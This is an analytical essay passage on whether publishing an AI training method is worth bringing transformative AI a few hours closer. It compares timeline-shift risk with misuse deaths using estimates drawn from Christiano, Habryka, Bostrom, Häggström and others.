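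Christiano first objected that if ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion, then the founding of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's managers, the invention of the transformer and many other events deserve similar credit, and the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment. Habryka replied by roughly estimating total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, assuming that it varies by about half from year to year, and attributing half of that variation to products. That makes the variation due to products $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that.

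Christiano then said he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised total investment by 2% to 5%, and he conceded part of the bookkeeping point. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because some push it up while others push it down. Another commenter gave the simpler case of two founders who start a company that neither could have started alone. Each is responsible for the whole company, so their separate effects add up to twice the total. Reviewers should expect the same with research results, and shouldn't reject an estimate merely because the estimates add up to more than the field's actual progress.

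The two men still disagreed about how much timelines would move. Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring general AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. If progress rose in proportion to investment, a one-year increase of that size would bring it forward by 7 to 18 days, so he was assuming that extra money buys less progress than existing investment does. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have slowed AI by one to four weeks.

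Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly into building general AI, so it would speed progress three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. He based this multiplier on an old guess of his that money spent on AI applications speeds general AI a tenth as much as money spent on research aimed at it. Multiplying 2% to 5% by three to five gives an effective 6% to 25%, which over a year comes to 3 to 13 weeks. He added the rest for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

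The two estimates start from the same $10 billion but differ by several weeks because of a multiplier that Habryka was very unsure of. The $10 billion was no more certain than the multiplier. Another commenter thought the big technology companies could not have spent as much as Habryka assumed, and put their spending closer to $50 billion than to several hundred billion.

### Would someone else have done it?

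Christiano's other objection was that ChatGPT mostly changed when the money arrived. He called this replaceability "a huge correction term" and preferred to ask how much money ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long. He thought ChatGPT caused a sensation because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that they would probably have noticed by the time GPT-4 came out.

GPT-4 was released only 15 weeks later. A shift of one to four weeks would require the whole field to move 7% to 27% faster during that time, which is a large speedup. Christiano's estimate is easier to believe if some of the extra investment lasted beyond GPT-4's release, in which case GPT-4 would not have been a full replacement.

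They disagreed about RLHF in the same way. Christiano said other people would have done it sooner or later. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have turned to language models and done something equally good without the earlier work. Habryka replied that the only other lab to set up RLHF before ChatGPT was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. He thought Schulman might have stayed away from the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI.

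They got a test case a few weeks later, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot appeared and behaved badly in public. One commenter guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as evidence that the substitutes for RLHF were much worse. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, since earlier models without RLHF didn't have some of its faults. Neither side could settle the matter with only one example and no certainty about how Microsoft had trained it.

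Conjecture disputed the replaceability argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), arguing that few researchers work at the cutting edge, so an idea that seems obvious to one of them may go unused for years. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is prompted to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group around the game AI Dungeon knew about the technique for a few years before it spread widely, and companies then began training models to do it. Conjecture also warned that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration because others would soon have caused it, the accelerations would quickly add up.

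The chain-of-thought example is a good reason not to assume that $L$ is short. But it doesn't show that replaceability is a mistake, because a reviewer who thinks an idea would otherwise go unnoticed for three years can set $L$ to three years. The warning about adding up is harder to answer. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about misuse, and it applies whenever a reviewer's decision sets an example for others.

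### Shorter leads since 2023

By 2026 there was better evidence on how quickly developers catch up with each other. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, by the team behind WeirdML, a test of machine-learning skills, reports that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the first really capable open one followed four months later. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

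An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months, so it has not kept shrinking. *How far behind are open models*, also from the WeirdML team, suggests that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. For cyber capabilities, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

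These figures are a rough guide to $L$. They compare whole models, and a developer can match a rival's score without discovering the same technique. They also measure how long followers take to catch up with leaders, while a university team about to publish needs to know how long the leaders would take to find its result. But leads on whole models have shrunk from over a year to about four months. If leads on individual results have shrunk by the same proportion, a result with the same effect on the field's pace now shifts timelines less than a third as far as it would have in 2023.

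### AI's growing share of AI research

The other change, which works in the opposite direction, is that AI systems now do a good deal of AI research themselves, so a result that improves them can speed up the field directly. RLHF, by contrast, affected AI progress mostly through money, by making products people wanted.

Cunningham and colleagues collect evidence on how much AI contributes to research and other technical work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models it released in 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, put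 the gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Workers can easily misjudge their own productivity, and much of the research process, especially running experiments, doesn't get faster just because people write code faster. But the trend is clear enough to rule out reusing a value of $s$ from 2020 for a result about AI agents.

### Does a small speed-up compound?

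If better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, a small speed-up today might seem to grow into a large one. Conjecture made a version of this argument in a 2023 post, with a graph in which AI capabilities rise exponentially towards a lethal level and a slight early push makes them reach it much sooner.

In a comment on Conjecture's post, a researcher who had worked on alignment at DeepMind disputed that the push on the graph was slight, saying it equaled the progress everyone else combined would make in a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. The researcher also argued that compounding adds nothing on an exponential curve, so the timeline shift is just the time the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress.

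Conjecture answered with an example about money. If a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment today and that sum grows by 20% a year, it will reach about $12 billion in ten years. But if all investment in AI grows at the same rate, the discovery's share of the total stays the same, so the example does not show that the timeline shift grows.

To illustrate the researcher's argument, suppose two trains leave the same station an hour apart and speed up in the same way along the route. The distance between them grows, but the second still arrives an hour after the first. Similarly, a field that gets one day ahead may later have a much larger lead in capability, but still reach transformative AI only one day sooner. This also holds for growth faster than exponential, as long as the pace of progress depends only on how capable AI already is.

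The pace also depends on the number of researchers and chips, which is growing for other reasons. A field that is a day ahead tackles each problem a day earlier, with slightly fewer people and chips than it would have had a day later, so its head start tends to shrink. The head start can grow if the result draws in people or money that would never have come otherwise. This is why Habryka worried as much about ChatGPT bringing new companies into the race as about the weeks themselves.

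Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether AI research has begun to sustain its own acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added researchers or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. The calculation follows a gain in efficiency around a loop:

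1. A 1% gain in efficiency makes models better by about 0.065 ECI points.
2. Better models make research more productive, by an unknown percentage for each point.
3. Each 1% of extra research effort eventually raises efficiency by about another 1%.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1%. A 1% gain adds 0.065 ECI points, so this happens if each point makes research at least 15% more productive (0.065 × 15% is about 1%). Cunningham and colleagues estimate only 9% per point, based on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and a 16-point rise in its models' ECI since February 2025. At that rate, a 1% gain leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and the gains shrink toward zero.

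The 9% could be too high or too low. Replacing Anthropic's fourfold gain with METR's range of 1.4 to 2 times gives only 2% to 4% per point. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful for research, so the newest models may add more per point. The calculation also leaves out the extra revenue from better models, which pays for more chips and would make the threshold easier to reach. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress probably isn't sustaining its own acceleration yet, but could in the near future.

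When estimating the effect of a single result, the reviewer doesn't need to add a factor for compounding, even if the threshold is crossed. Crossing it would increase the capability gained in each day of head start, but a one-day head start would still be one day, for the same reason that the second train still arrives an hour late. The main effect would be to bring transformative AI closer whether or not she publishes. Transformative AI might then arrive before another group found the result, in which case she should multiply the speed-up by the time remaining instead of by $L$.

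### The long-task method: 17.5 hours

In the example, publishing the long-task method makes the whole field 0.4% faster until another group would have published it. This would be true if, for instance, AI agents did a tenth of the field's research work and the method made that tenth 4% more productive. With a lead of half a year, the timeline shift is

$$0.004 \times 0.5 = 0.002 \text{ years},$$

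or about 17.5 hours.

The 0.4% speed-up is an invented figure, like the added misuse risk. It is about what Christiano guessed for all his work on RLHF and language models, and it would have been a lot for a single training method in 2020. It is more plausible now because agents do part of the research, and it could be too low. If agents did half of the field's research instead of a tenth, the speed-up would be 2% and the shift would be more than three and a half days.

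The lead matters just as much. If other groups needed four months to find the method, the shift would be about 12 hours, and if they needed two years, nearly three days. Waiting three months before publishing would halve the original figure to about 9 hours. If the leading AI companies already use the method secretly, the shift is close to zero however long everyone else would take.

Nobody would notice a change of 17.5 hours in the arrival of transformative AI, but other people are making the same kind of decision as the reviewer. If a hundred teams each published a result like this one, and none of the results would have replaced another, transformative AI would arrive 73 days sooner.

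## What a year before transformative AI is worth

Publishing the long-task method would bring transformative AI about 17.5 hours closer. To judge how much that matters, the reviewer needs to know what people would have gained and lost by waiting those extra hours.

Delaying transformative AI has three effects. It gives people longer to prepare, which lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe. If a catastrophe happens anyway, it happens later, so its victims live a little longer. And if transformative AI turns out well, benefits such as cures for diseases arrive later, and some people die waiting for them. The risk per lost year, r, covers only the first of these effects.

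### Counting only the extra days of life

An anonymous writer posted a rough estimate online, hoping others would correct it, that delaying AI by one day is worth about $0.5 billion. The writer started from the charity evaluator GiveWell's figure that $300 million in extra donations would save about 30,000 lives, or one life per $10,000. If each person saved lives another 50 years, that is roughly $0.50 per day of life. The writer then assumed a 10% chance that AI kills everyone and rounded the world's population up to ten billion. A one-day delay would give each person one more day if AI does kill everyone, so the expected gain is a billion days of life, worth $0.5 billion at $0.50 per day.

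This calculation assumes that nobody uses the extra day to reduce the 10% chance of a catastrophe. Suppose instead that r is 1 percentage point. A day of preparation then lowers the chance by 1/365 of a point, which saves about 274,000 of the ten billion people on average. If each has 40 years left, they gain four billion days, worth $2 billion at the same price. If r is 0.1 points, the preparation is worth only $0.2 billion, less than the extra day itself.

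The estimate also leaves out the people who would die during a delay. About 60 million people die each year, or 164,000 a day. If transformative AI would end those deaths and has a 90% chance of going well, a day's delay leads to about 148,000 more deaths in expectation. That loss outweighs the billion days gained if each of those people would otherwise have lived at least another 18.5 years.

The price of $0.50 per day of life is also doubtful. One commenter pointed out that this is what donors currently pay to add a day to someone's life, which is much less than the day is worth. Righetti used the US government's figure of $8.75 million per life, which comes to about $600 a day over 40 years. At that rate, the same billion days are worth about $600 billion.

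### How much risk a year of preparation removes

We can estimate r by multiplying the risk if transformative AI arrived now by the share of that risk that a year's work would remove.

| Risk if transformative AI arrived now | r if a year's work removes 1% of the risk | r if a year's work removes 10% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 0.1 points | 1 point |
| 1% | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |

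Two people who agree that the risk is 10% can therefore give estimates of r that differ by a factor of ten. The value of r also changes over time. If each year's work removes the same share of the remaining risk, r shrinks as the risk does.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) estimated r at about 1 percentage point. The philosopher Toby Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 10%, but he assumed that people would work hard to prevent one. McAleese thought the risk could be 90% or more if nobody had done any safety work, and chose 50% for a superintelligent AI (one much smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field) built in 2022. If safety researchers needed about 50 years to remove that risk, they would remove about 1 point a year.

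McAleese expected researchers to solve the easiest safety problems first, which would slow later progress. But the number of researchers was growing, and they would learn more as AI systems came to resemble the ones that matter. McAleese guessed that these effects would roughly cancel, so that the risk would fall at a constant rate. Both the 50% and the 50 years are very uncertain, but McAleese argued that they only need to be within a factor of ten of the true values, because most other existential risks are far smaller.

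The other risks matter because delaying AI also delays the protection that a safe superintelligent AI could provide against them. Some of these risks, such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroid impacts, accumulate each year. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese put their total at about 0.003 percentage points a year, roughly 1/300 of the 1 point that a year of safety work removes. The risks from new technologies other than AI, especially engineered pandemics, are larger, and Ord's estimates for them add up to about 8% this century.

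If that 8% is spread evenly, each year of delay adds 0.08 points of risk. Delay still lowers the total risk by 0.92 points a year if r is 1, but by only 0.02 points if r is 0.1. So McAleese's case for delay barely holds if r has been overestimated tenfold, and it fails under that same error if most of the danger from engineered pandemics falls in the next few decades.

The same comparison shows when to stop waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers a case in which the risk from deploying advanced AI falls by 10% a year while other causes of extinction add 0.1 percentage points of risk a year. Waiting stops reducing total risk once the AI risk is down to about 1%, because another year of safety work then removes only as much risk as the other causes add.

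Other estimates of r come from an argument in the comments on Grace's (2025) essay *Winning the power to lose*. Greenblatt guessed there that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a half, or maybe a third. If the risk is 10%, that makes r between 1.7 and 2.5 percentage points. But he meant a pause at the best possible moment, when AI systems can do all the safety work themselves, so an ordinary year should be worth less.

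Matthew Barnett, who considers himself an accelerationist, put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at about 4%. He doubted that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce that risk, because he thought safety researchers learn from building and using AI systems and a pause would stop that learning. This is a better argument against pauses than against small delays. If the reviewer withholds one training method, AI development continues and safety researchers still have new systems to study, so r could be higher for her decision than for a pause.

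Waiting could also add risk. McAleese worried that as chips get cheaper, more groups will be able to afford dangerous AI, including groups with no safety staff. On these views, r could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 2 points, and nobody has measured it.

### If future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that if future people count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers existential risk, because a catastrophe would destroy the good future that a delay only postpones.

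Suppose civilisation could last a billion years after transformative AI, with every year equally valuable. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the total value. Lowering existential risk by 1 percentage point saves a hundredth of it, as much as a ten-million-year delay would lose. Even if r were only 0.01 points, a year's delay would save 100,000 times as much value as it lost. On this view, nearly any positive r justifies delay.

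The result depends on civilisation lasting that long once it gets past AI. Suppose instead that every century carries a 20% risk of an existential catastrophe. Civilisation would then last about five centuries on average, so removing 1 point of risk would be worth five years instead of ten million, and a year's delay would be worthwhile only if r is above 0.2 points.

The philosopher David Thorstad has made this argument in detail. According to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*, reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable only if the present danger lasts less than 50 centuries, the risk then falls below 1% a century, and each century is more valuable than the last. He considered three reasons to expect such a future, including that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, and found none convincing. Someone who agrees with McAleese that a safe superintelligent AI could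 remove most other risks has a reason to expect the risk to fall, but is then relying on AI to produce the long future that makes caution about AI so valuable.

The value of the future also depends on more than whether a catastrophe happens. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that focusing only on existential risk makes sense if likely futures are either extremely good or nearly worthless, and finds the arguments that they are inadequate. The values, institutions and distribution of power that people settle on this century might last for a very long time. An extra year could help people choose better ones, a benefit not included in r, or it could give more influence to governments that would choose worse ones.

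Barnett objects instead that AI systems that wiped out humanity might build a civilisation of their own, whereas an asteroid that killed all complex life would leave nobody to enjoy the next billion years. He argues that an impartial person can't simply assume the AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one, and that people who do are favouring their own species. He compares AI replacing humanity to each generation dying and leaving the world to the next. If the AI civilisation would be just as valuable, the loss is mainly the deaths of people now alive, which have to be weighed against the deaths that delay causes.

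Critics reply that AI systems might feel nothing, or might care about things that have no value to anyone else. Barnett says that an AI civilisation could also be better than a human one, and he suggests suspending judgement.

But the problem remains even if we suspend judgement, because a tiny difference in value matters over a billion years. If r is 0.1 points, a year's delay is worthwhile if the AI civilisation would be worse on average by more than one part in a million, and speeding up is worthwhile if it would be better by that much. So Barnett's argument makes it unclear whether the long-term effect of delay is good or bad, but it doesn't make that effect small. Someone could still ignore it if they care mainly about people alive today or in the near future, as Barnett says he largely does.

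### If only living people count

On a person-affecting view, it's possible to calculate how large r must be for delay to pay. Suppose transformative AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and a catastrophe would kill everyone. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year:

$$\frac{60\text{ million}}{8.2\text{ billion}} = 0.0073 = 0.73\%.$$

A year's delay therefore leads to the deaths of 0.73% of everyone alive. It saves more people than that only if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than 0.73 percentage points, so r must be greater than that. In the comments on Grace's essay, Greenblatt rounded the yearly death rate to 0.7%, and another commenter, Logan Riggs, rounded it to 1%.

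Changing the assumptions mostly lowers this break-even:

- If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, the break-even is 0.37 points.
- If AI has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, the benefits arrive only 90% of the time, and the break-even is 0.66 points.
- If AI cured diseases but didn't stop ageing, the people it saved might gain 10 years each, because most people who die are old. A catastrophe would cost the average person about 40 years. Counting years of life instead of deaths, the break-even is 0.18 points.

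The reduction that would justify a year's delay also depends on whose lives someone cares about most. Young children rarely die, so Riggs thought people who care mainly about their own young children should accept a year's delay for a reduction of 0.1 points, or possibly 0.02. Someone who cares mainly about an elderly parent would want well over 0.73 points.

Long delays are harder to justify than short ones. *Guys I might be an e/acc*, whose title refers to a movement for faster technological progress, considers a ten-year pause when the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If AI would end all deaths, 600 million people, or 7.3% of the world's population, would die because of the pause. To save more lives than that, the pause would have to bring the risk below 2.7%. The risk would have to fall by an average of 0.73 percentage points a year, even though less risk remains to be removed each year.

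### Bostrom's surgery comparison

Bostrom returned to the question of delay more than twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, this time counting only people who already exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. He estimates that the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, and $x$ is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching gives people a longer life on average when

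$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40.$$

This holds for any $x$ below about 97%. But few people think the only choice is between launching now and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long it's worth waiting for safety research to lower the risk.

Suppose the risk from launching AI is 50% and each year of safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk. Bostrom's model then favors launching immediately. Waiting a year lowers the risk from 50% to 49.5%, a gain of half a point. But people also die during that year. The model assumes a constant yearly chance of death, which is 2.5% if people have an average of 40 years left. AI would have had only a 50% chance of saving those who die, so waiting loses the equivalent of about 1.25 points. If safety work instead removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, the first year's gain would be 5 points, and the best choice would be to wait about nine years, until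 the risk fell to about 19%.

Bostrom's 2.5% makes a large difference here because it is more than three times the actual death rate. The world's population is fairly young, so only 0.73% of people die in a year. At that rate, the first year of waiting in the 1% case loses 0.37 points and gains 0.5, so waiting is better. Bostrom's figure is more realistic for a delay of several decades, since people alive today will age and more of them will die each year. But 0.73% is much closer for a shift of a few hours in the next few years.

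Bostrom also finds that it is usually better to wait longer if people care less about years in the distant future, because the centuries of extra life then count for less. It is better to launch sooner if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, and later if each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many. On this last assumption, he points out that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails.

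In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström objected strongly to Bostrom's analysis. He noted that in some of Bostrom's cases it is best to launch immediately even when the risk is 95%. He thought most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in return for a thousand-year life, and that Bostrom left out much of what they care about, including future generations. He also argued that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a question Bostrom doesn't discuss.

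Bostrom says that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account of ethics, and that he wanted to work out what one part of a more plausible view would imply. He also argues that governments and voters give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now. Häggström had expected a defence of this kind and did not accept it, because Bostrom chose which view to publish on first, and policymakers may take the result literally.

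Another reader found a problem that arises even if only living people count. Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the share of people who die at launch, instead of the chance that everyone dies. Killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years would then be an improvement, since 3% of 1,400 years is an average of 42 years per person and people now have only 40 left. Hardly anyone would accept that trade, so the average length of living people's lives can't be the only thing that matters.

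Häggström's demand for consent is harder to apply to the long-task method. The reviewer can't hold a world vote over 17.5 hours. Whether she publishes or withholds the method, she affects billions of people without their consent.

### How much risk people would accept to avoid a year's delay

Few people hold either a purely person-affecting view or the view in *Astronomical Waste*. In the comments on Grace's essay, several people tried to say how much risk a year's delay would have to remove before they would want it. Their figures are thresholds that r would have to reach, not estimates of r.

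Greenblatt's first estimate, all things considered, was about 0.1 percentage points. Habryka thought this was far too high for society as a whole and guessed a figure closer to 0.01 points. He would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner.

Greenblatt and Habryka were answering different questions. Greenblatt was imagining that the United States was already delaying AI for safety reasons, and worried that a shock such as a nuclear war or a terrible pandemic might lead to AI being developed under worse government. He guessed that the chance of such a shock was about 1% a year. If the only harm from delay were the deaths of people waiting, he would accept a year's delay for just 0.002 points. Habryka agreed that the higher figure made sense once these other dangers were included.

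On the narrower question, Greenblatt was willing to delay for less than Habryka thought society would be. Greenblatt's 0.002 percentage points is about 1/350 of the 0.7% of people who die each year, so he in effect treats an existential catastrophe as about 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

Greenblatt and Barnett also disagreed about what ordinary people would want. Greenblatt guessed that most people's figure was closer to 0.1 points than 1, because they care more about their children and humanity's future than about defeating ageing. Barnett thought it was closer to 1, because societies spend far more on healthcare than on preventing human extinction, run up large government debts and have fewer children than they used to. Greenblatt replied that societies spend even less on fighting ageing, so by the same reasoning people don't care much about that either.

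People's spending is weak evidence for either side. Someone who spends nothing on preventing extinction may not care about it, may think the risk is tiny, or may think the money would do no good. Habryka's appeal to governments has a similar weakness, and Greenblatt noted that governments already accept nuclear risks they could probably reduce.

### Days now and days later

So far we have counted every day before transformative AI equally, but later days may be worth more. Researchers can probably learn more in a day when they can study nearly finished AI systems than when they have to guess what those systems will be like. Politicians may also act faster when the danger is easier to see.

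Christiano applied this idea to AI agents in 2023. He guessed that improving agents enough to speed up AI by one day would slow it down by half a day later, because developers would already have made the easiest improvements. He also guessed that a day of safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. The half day gained later would therefore make up for the day lost now. Transformative AI would arrive half a day sooner, but people would be just as well prepared.

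Christiano was unsure about both guesses. He was open to anything from none of the day to 0.9 of it coming back. If the time that comes back is worth twice as much as the time lost, the net effect ranges from losing the whole day to gaining the equivalent of 0.8 days. He also thought the later time might be worth much more than twice as much for policy work.

The half-day figure applied specifically to agents. If everything in AI moved forward by one day, transformative AI would arrive exactly one day sooner. Christiano expected slower progress later to offset more of a speedup in areas where companies had invested little, because they would invest more there later anyway and would find the easy improvements already made. He thought that any speedup from better software would probably be partly offset, but that speeding up AI by a day now with more or better chips would speed it up further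 later.

As of 2026, his guess looks too favourable for agents. In 2023 he contrasted the billions of dollars spent on larger language models with the few million that might be spent on agents. Agents now do much of the technical work at leading AI companies, so less of the time lost by speeding up AI is likely to be regained later. Transformative AI is also closer, so a day now may be worth nearly as much as a day later. If speeding up AI by a day now meant regaining only a fifth of a day later, and time later was worth 1.5 times as much as time now, the net loss would be equivalent to 0.7 days now.

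Bostrom's paper also values time just after advanced AI exists more than time before it. In some of its scenarios, safety work removes 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year before anyone has advanced AI, then removes it at a rate of 70% a year just after, when researchers can test the real system. He therefore often finds it best to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. But a faster start helps only if somebody pauses, and companies racing each other may not. A reviewer who brought the system closer by publishing the long-task method still couldn't make anyone pause once it existed.

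Christiano separately argued for publishing information about what AI systems can and can't do, which he thought would help companies take suitable precautions and governments see the danger in time. His "wild guess" was that these benefits were 5 to 10 times larger than the harm from speeding up AI. The researchers most eager to speed up AI already knew roughly what their models could do, so he expected outsiders to learn more from the information.

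This ratio applies to tests, their results and descriptions of how agents behave, along with small design details that are hard to separate from the results. In the long-task paper, it fits the measurements much better than it fits the training recipe. A recipe can speed up every developer while adding little to public understanding of the danger, so the reviewer shouldn't assume the same ratio for both.

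### The long-task method with three values of r

The method brings transformative AI forward by 0.002 years. Multiplying that by r, the existential risk added per year of earlier arrival, gives the risk that publication would add, before subtracting any benefit of earlier arrival. Nobody knows r, so the example uses three values.

| r | One way to arrive at it | Added risk | The same as a chance |
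|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10% risk, of which a year's work removes a tenth | 0.002 points | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.1 points | 10% risk, of which a year's work removes a hundredth | 0.0002 points | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 points | 1% risk, of which a year's work removes a hundredth | 0.00002 points | 1 in 5 million |

If only living people count and AI would end all deaths, earlier arrival also has a benefit of 0.73 points a year. With r at 1 point, the shift is still harmful overall, but only about a quarter as harmful as in the table. With r at 0.1 or 0.01 points, the shift does more good than harm, so the method's effect on timelines would give the reviewer no reason to delay it. If Greenblatt's 0.002 points is the right figure for what a year's delay loses, the shift is harmful at all three values of r.

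The table also assumes that none of the 17.5 hours is regained later. If half of them were, as Christiano guessed for agents in 2023, the added risks would be half as large. If the regained hours were also worth twice as much as the hours lost, the added risks would be zero.

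## Converting both harms to one unit

The long-task method would add 350 expected misuse deaths and bring transformative AI 17.5 hours closer. To compare the two, the reviewer can turn the hours into deaths as well. If an existential catastrophe would kill everyone alive, then

$$\text{acceleration deaths} = \text{timeline shift} \times r \times 8.2\text{ billion}.$$

If r is 0.1 percentage points, a shift of 0.002 years gives 0.002 × 0.001 × 8.2 billion = 16,400 expected deaths, equivalent to a 1 in 500,000 chance that everyone dies. The formula overstates the deaths somewhat, because some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, would leave most people alive.

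The formula also implies that one day of timeline shift is as bad as r × 8.2 billion / 365 misuse deaths.

| r | Misuse deaths equal to one day | Acceleration deaths from the method | Compared with 350 misuse deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 225,000 | 164,000 | 470 times as many |
| 0.1 points | 22,500 | 16,400 | 47 times as many |
| 0.01 points | 2,250 | 1,640 | 5 times as many |

The two harms are equal when

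$$r = \frac{350}{0.002 \times 8.2\text{ billion}} = 0.000021,$$

or about 0.002 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1% would have to think that a year's work removes only a five-hundredth of it. (It is a coincidence that this matches Greenblatt's threshold for accepting a year's delay.)

Changing the misuse estimate doesn't change which harm is larger. With the lead fixed at half a year, the alternative assumptions tried earlier gave between 25 and 625 misuse deaths. The two harms would then be equal at an r between 0.00015 and 0.004 points, which is still below the lowest value in the table.

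The length of the lead doesn't change which harm is larger either, because it multiplies both. If other groups needed two years to find the method, misuse deaths would rise to 1,400 and acceleration deaths, at an r of 0.1 points, to 65,600, which is still 47 times as many. This assumes that attackers and leading developers would otherwise wait equally long for the method. If the leading companies already use it in secret, misuse is the larger harm.

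### Subtracting the deaths that earlier arrival prevents

The table leaves out the people who would die waiting for transformative AI. If AI prevented all 60 million deaths a year, getting it 0.002 years sooner would save about 120,000 people. Bostrom uses a slightly higher death rate of 170,000 a day, which gives 124,000.

With r at 1 point, publication still adds about 44,000 deaths after this subtraction. With r at 0.1 points it prevents about 104,000, and at 0.01 points about 118,000. The break-even for a person-affecting view is 0.73 points, and including the 350 misuse deaths moves it by only 0.002 points. At an r of 0.1 points, publication would be harmful on balance only if the misuse estimate were almost 300 times too low. The value of time therefore determines the answer in this example, and the reviewer could spend months improving her misuse estimate without changing it.

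The 120,000 is an upper limit because it assumes that AI would eventually end every kind of death. The total number of lives saved would be the same even if new treatments took 20 years to reach everyone, since each stage of the rollout would still come 17.5 hours sooner. The total depends on how far the death rate eventually falls. At an r of 0.1 points, publication prevents more deaths than it causes as long as AI eventually cuts the death rate by more than about 14%.

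### Counting catastrophes instead of deaths

A reviewer who cares about future generations will think that counting living people misses most of what extinction would destroy, so she can use the probability of an existential catastrophe as her unit. *microdooms averted by working on ai safety* calls a one-in-a-million chance of such a catastrophe a "microdoom" and equates it with losing about 8,000 living people. With r at 0.1 points, the method's timeline shift adds two microdooms.

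To put misuse in the same unit, she needs the chance that an epidemic would end in extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, assumed 1 in 10,000 for a global pandemic that starts with research on dangerous pathogens. The method adds a 1 in 4,000 chance of an epidemic, so the added chance of extinction through misuse is

$$\frac{1}{4{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 2.5\text{ in }100\text{ million}.$$

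The timeline shift adds 2 in a million, 80 times as much as misuse, compared with 47 times as much when counting deaths among living people. The ratio grows because an average epidemic in the example kills 1.4 million people, about 1/5,900 of the world's population, but counts here as only 1/10,000 of an extinction. If more than one epidemic in 5,900 ended in extinction, caring about future generations would instead make misuse look relatively worse. Misuse would match acceleration at an r of 0.1 points if one epidemic in 125 ended in extinction.

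Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary" and meant it to be conservative. But they had global pandemics in mind, and Righetti's definition of an epidemic starts at 10,000 deaths, so the figure may be too high for the example. Another of their models offers a rough check. Past terrorist attacks with chemical and biological weapons were about three times rarer for each tenfold increase in deaths. If that pattern held for larger attacks, one in 700 of those that kill at least 10,000 people would kill more than five billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a tenth of attacks that large would lead to extinction, so one in 7,000 of the attacks that kill at least 10,000 people would do so.

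That is close to their other figure, though it extrapolates from mostly small attacks to the death of most of humanity. Accepting it also means accepting that the average epidemic would kill about 18 million people, which would raise the 350 misuse deaths to about 4,500. Righetti's forecasters doubted that human-caused epidemics would get that large.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimate that extinction would destroy 16 million billion years of life if ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any one time for the next 1.6 million years. A 2 in a million chance of extinction is then an expected loss of 32 billion years. If each of the 120,000 people saved by earlier arrival gained 50 years, the total gain would be only 6 million years. The benefit of earlier arrival therefore hardly matters by this measure, although it outweighed everything else on the person-affecting view.

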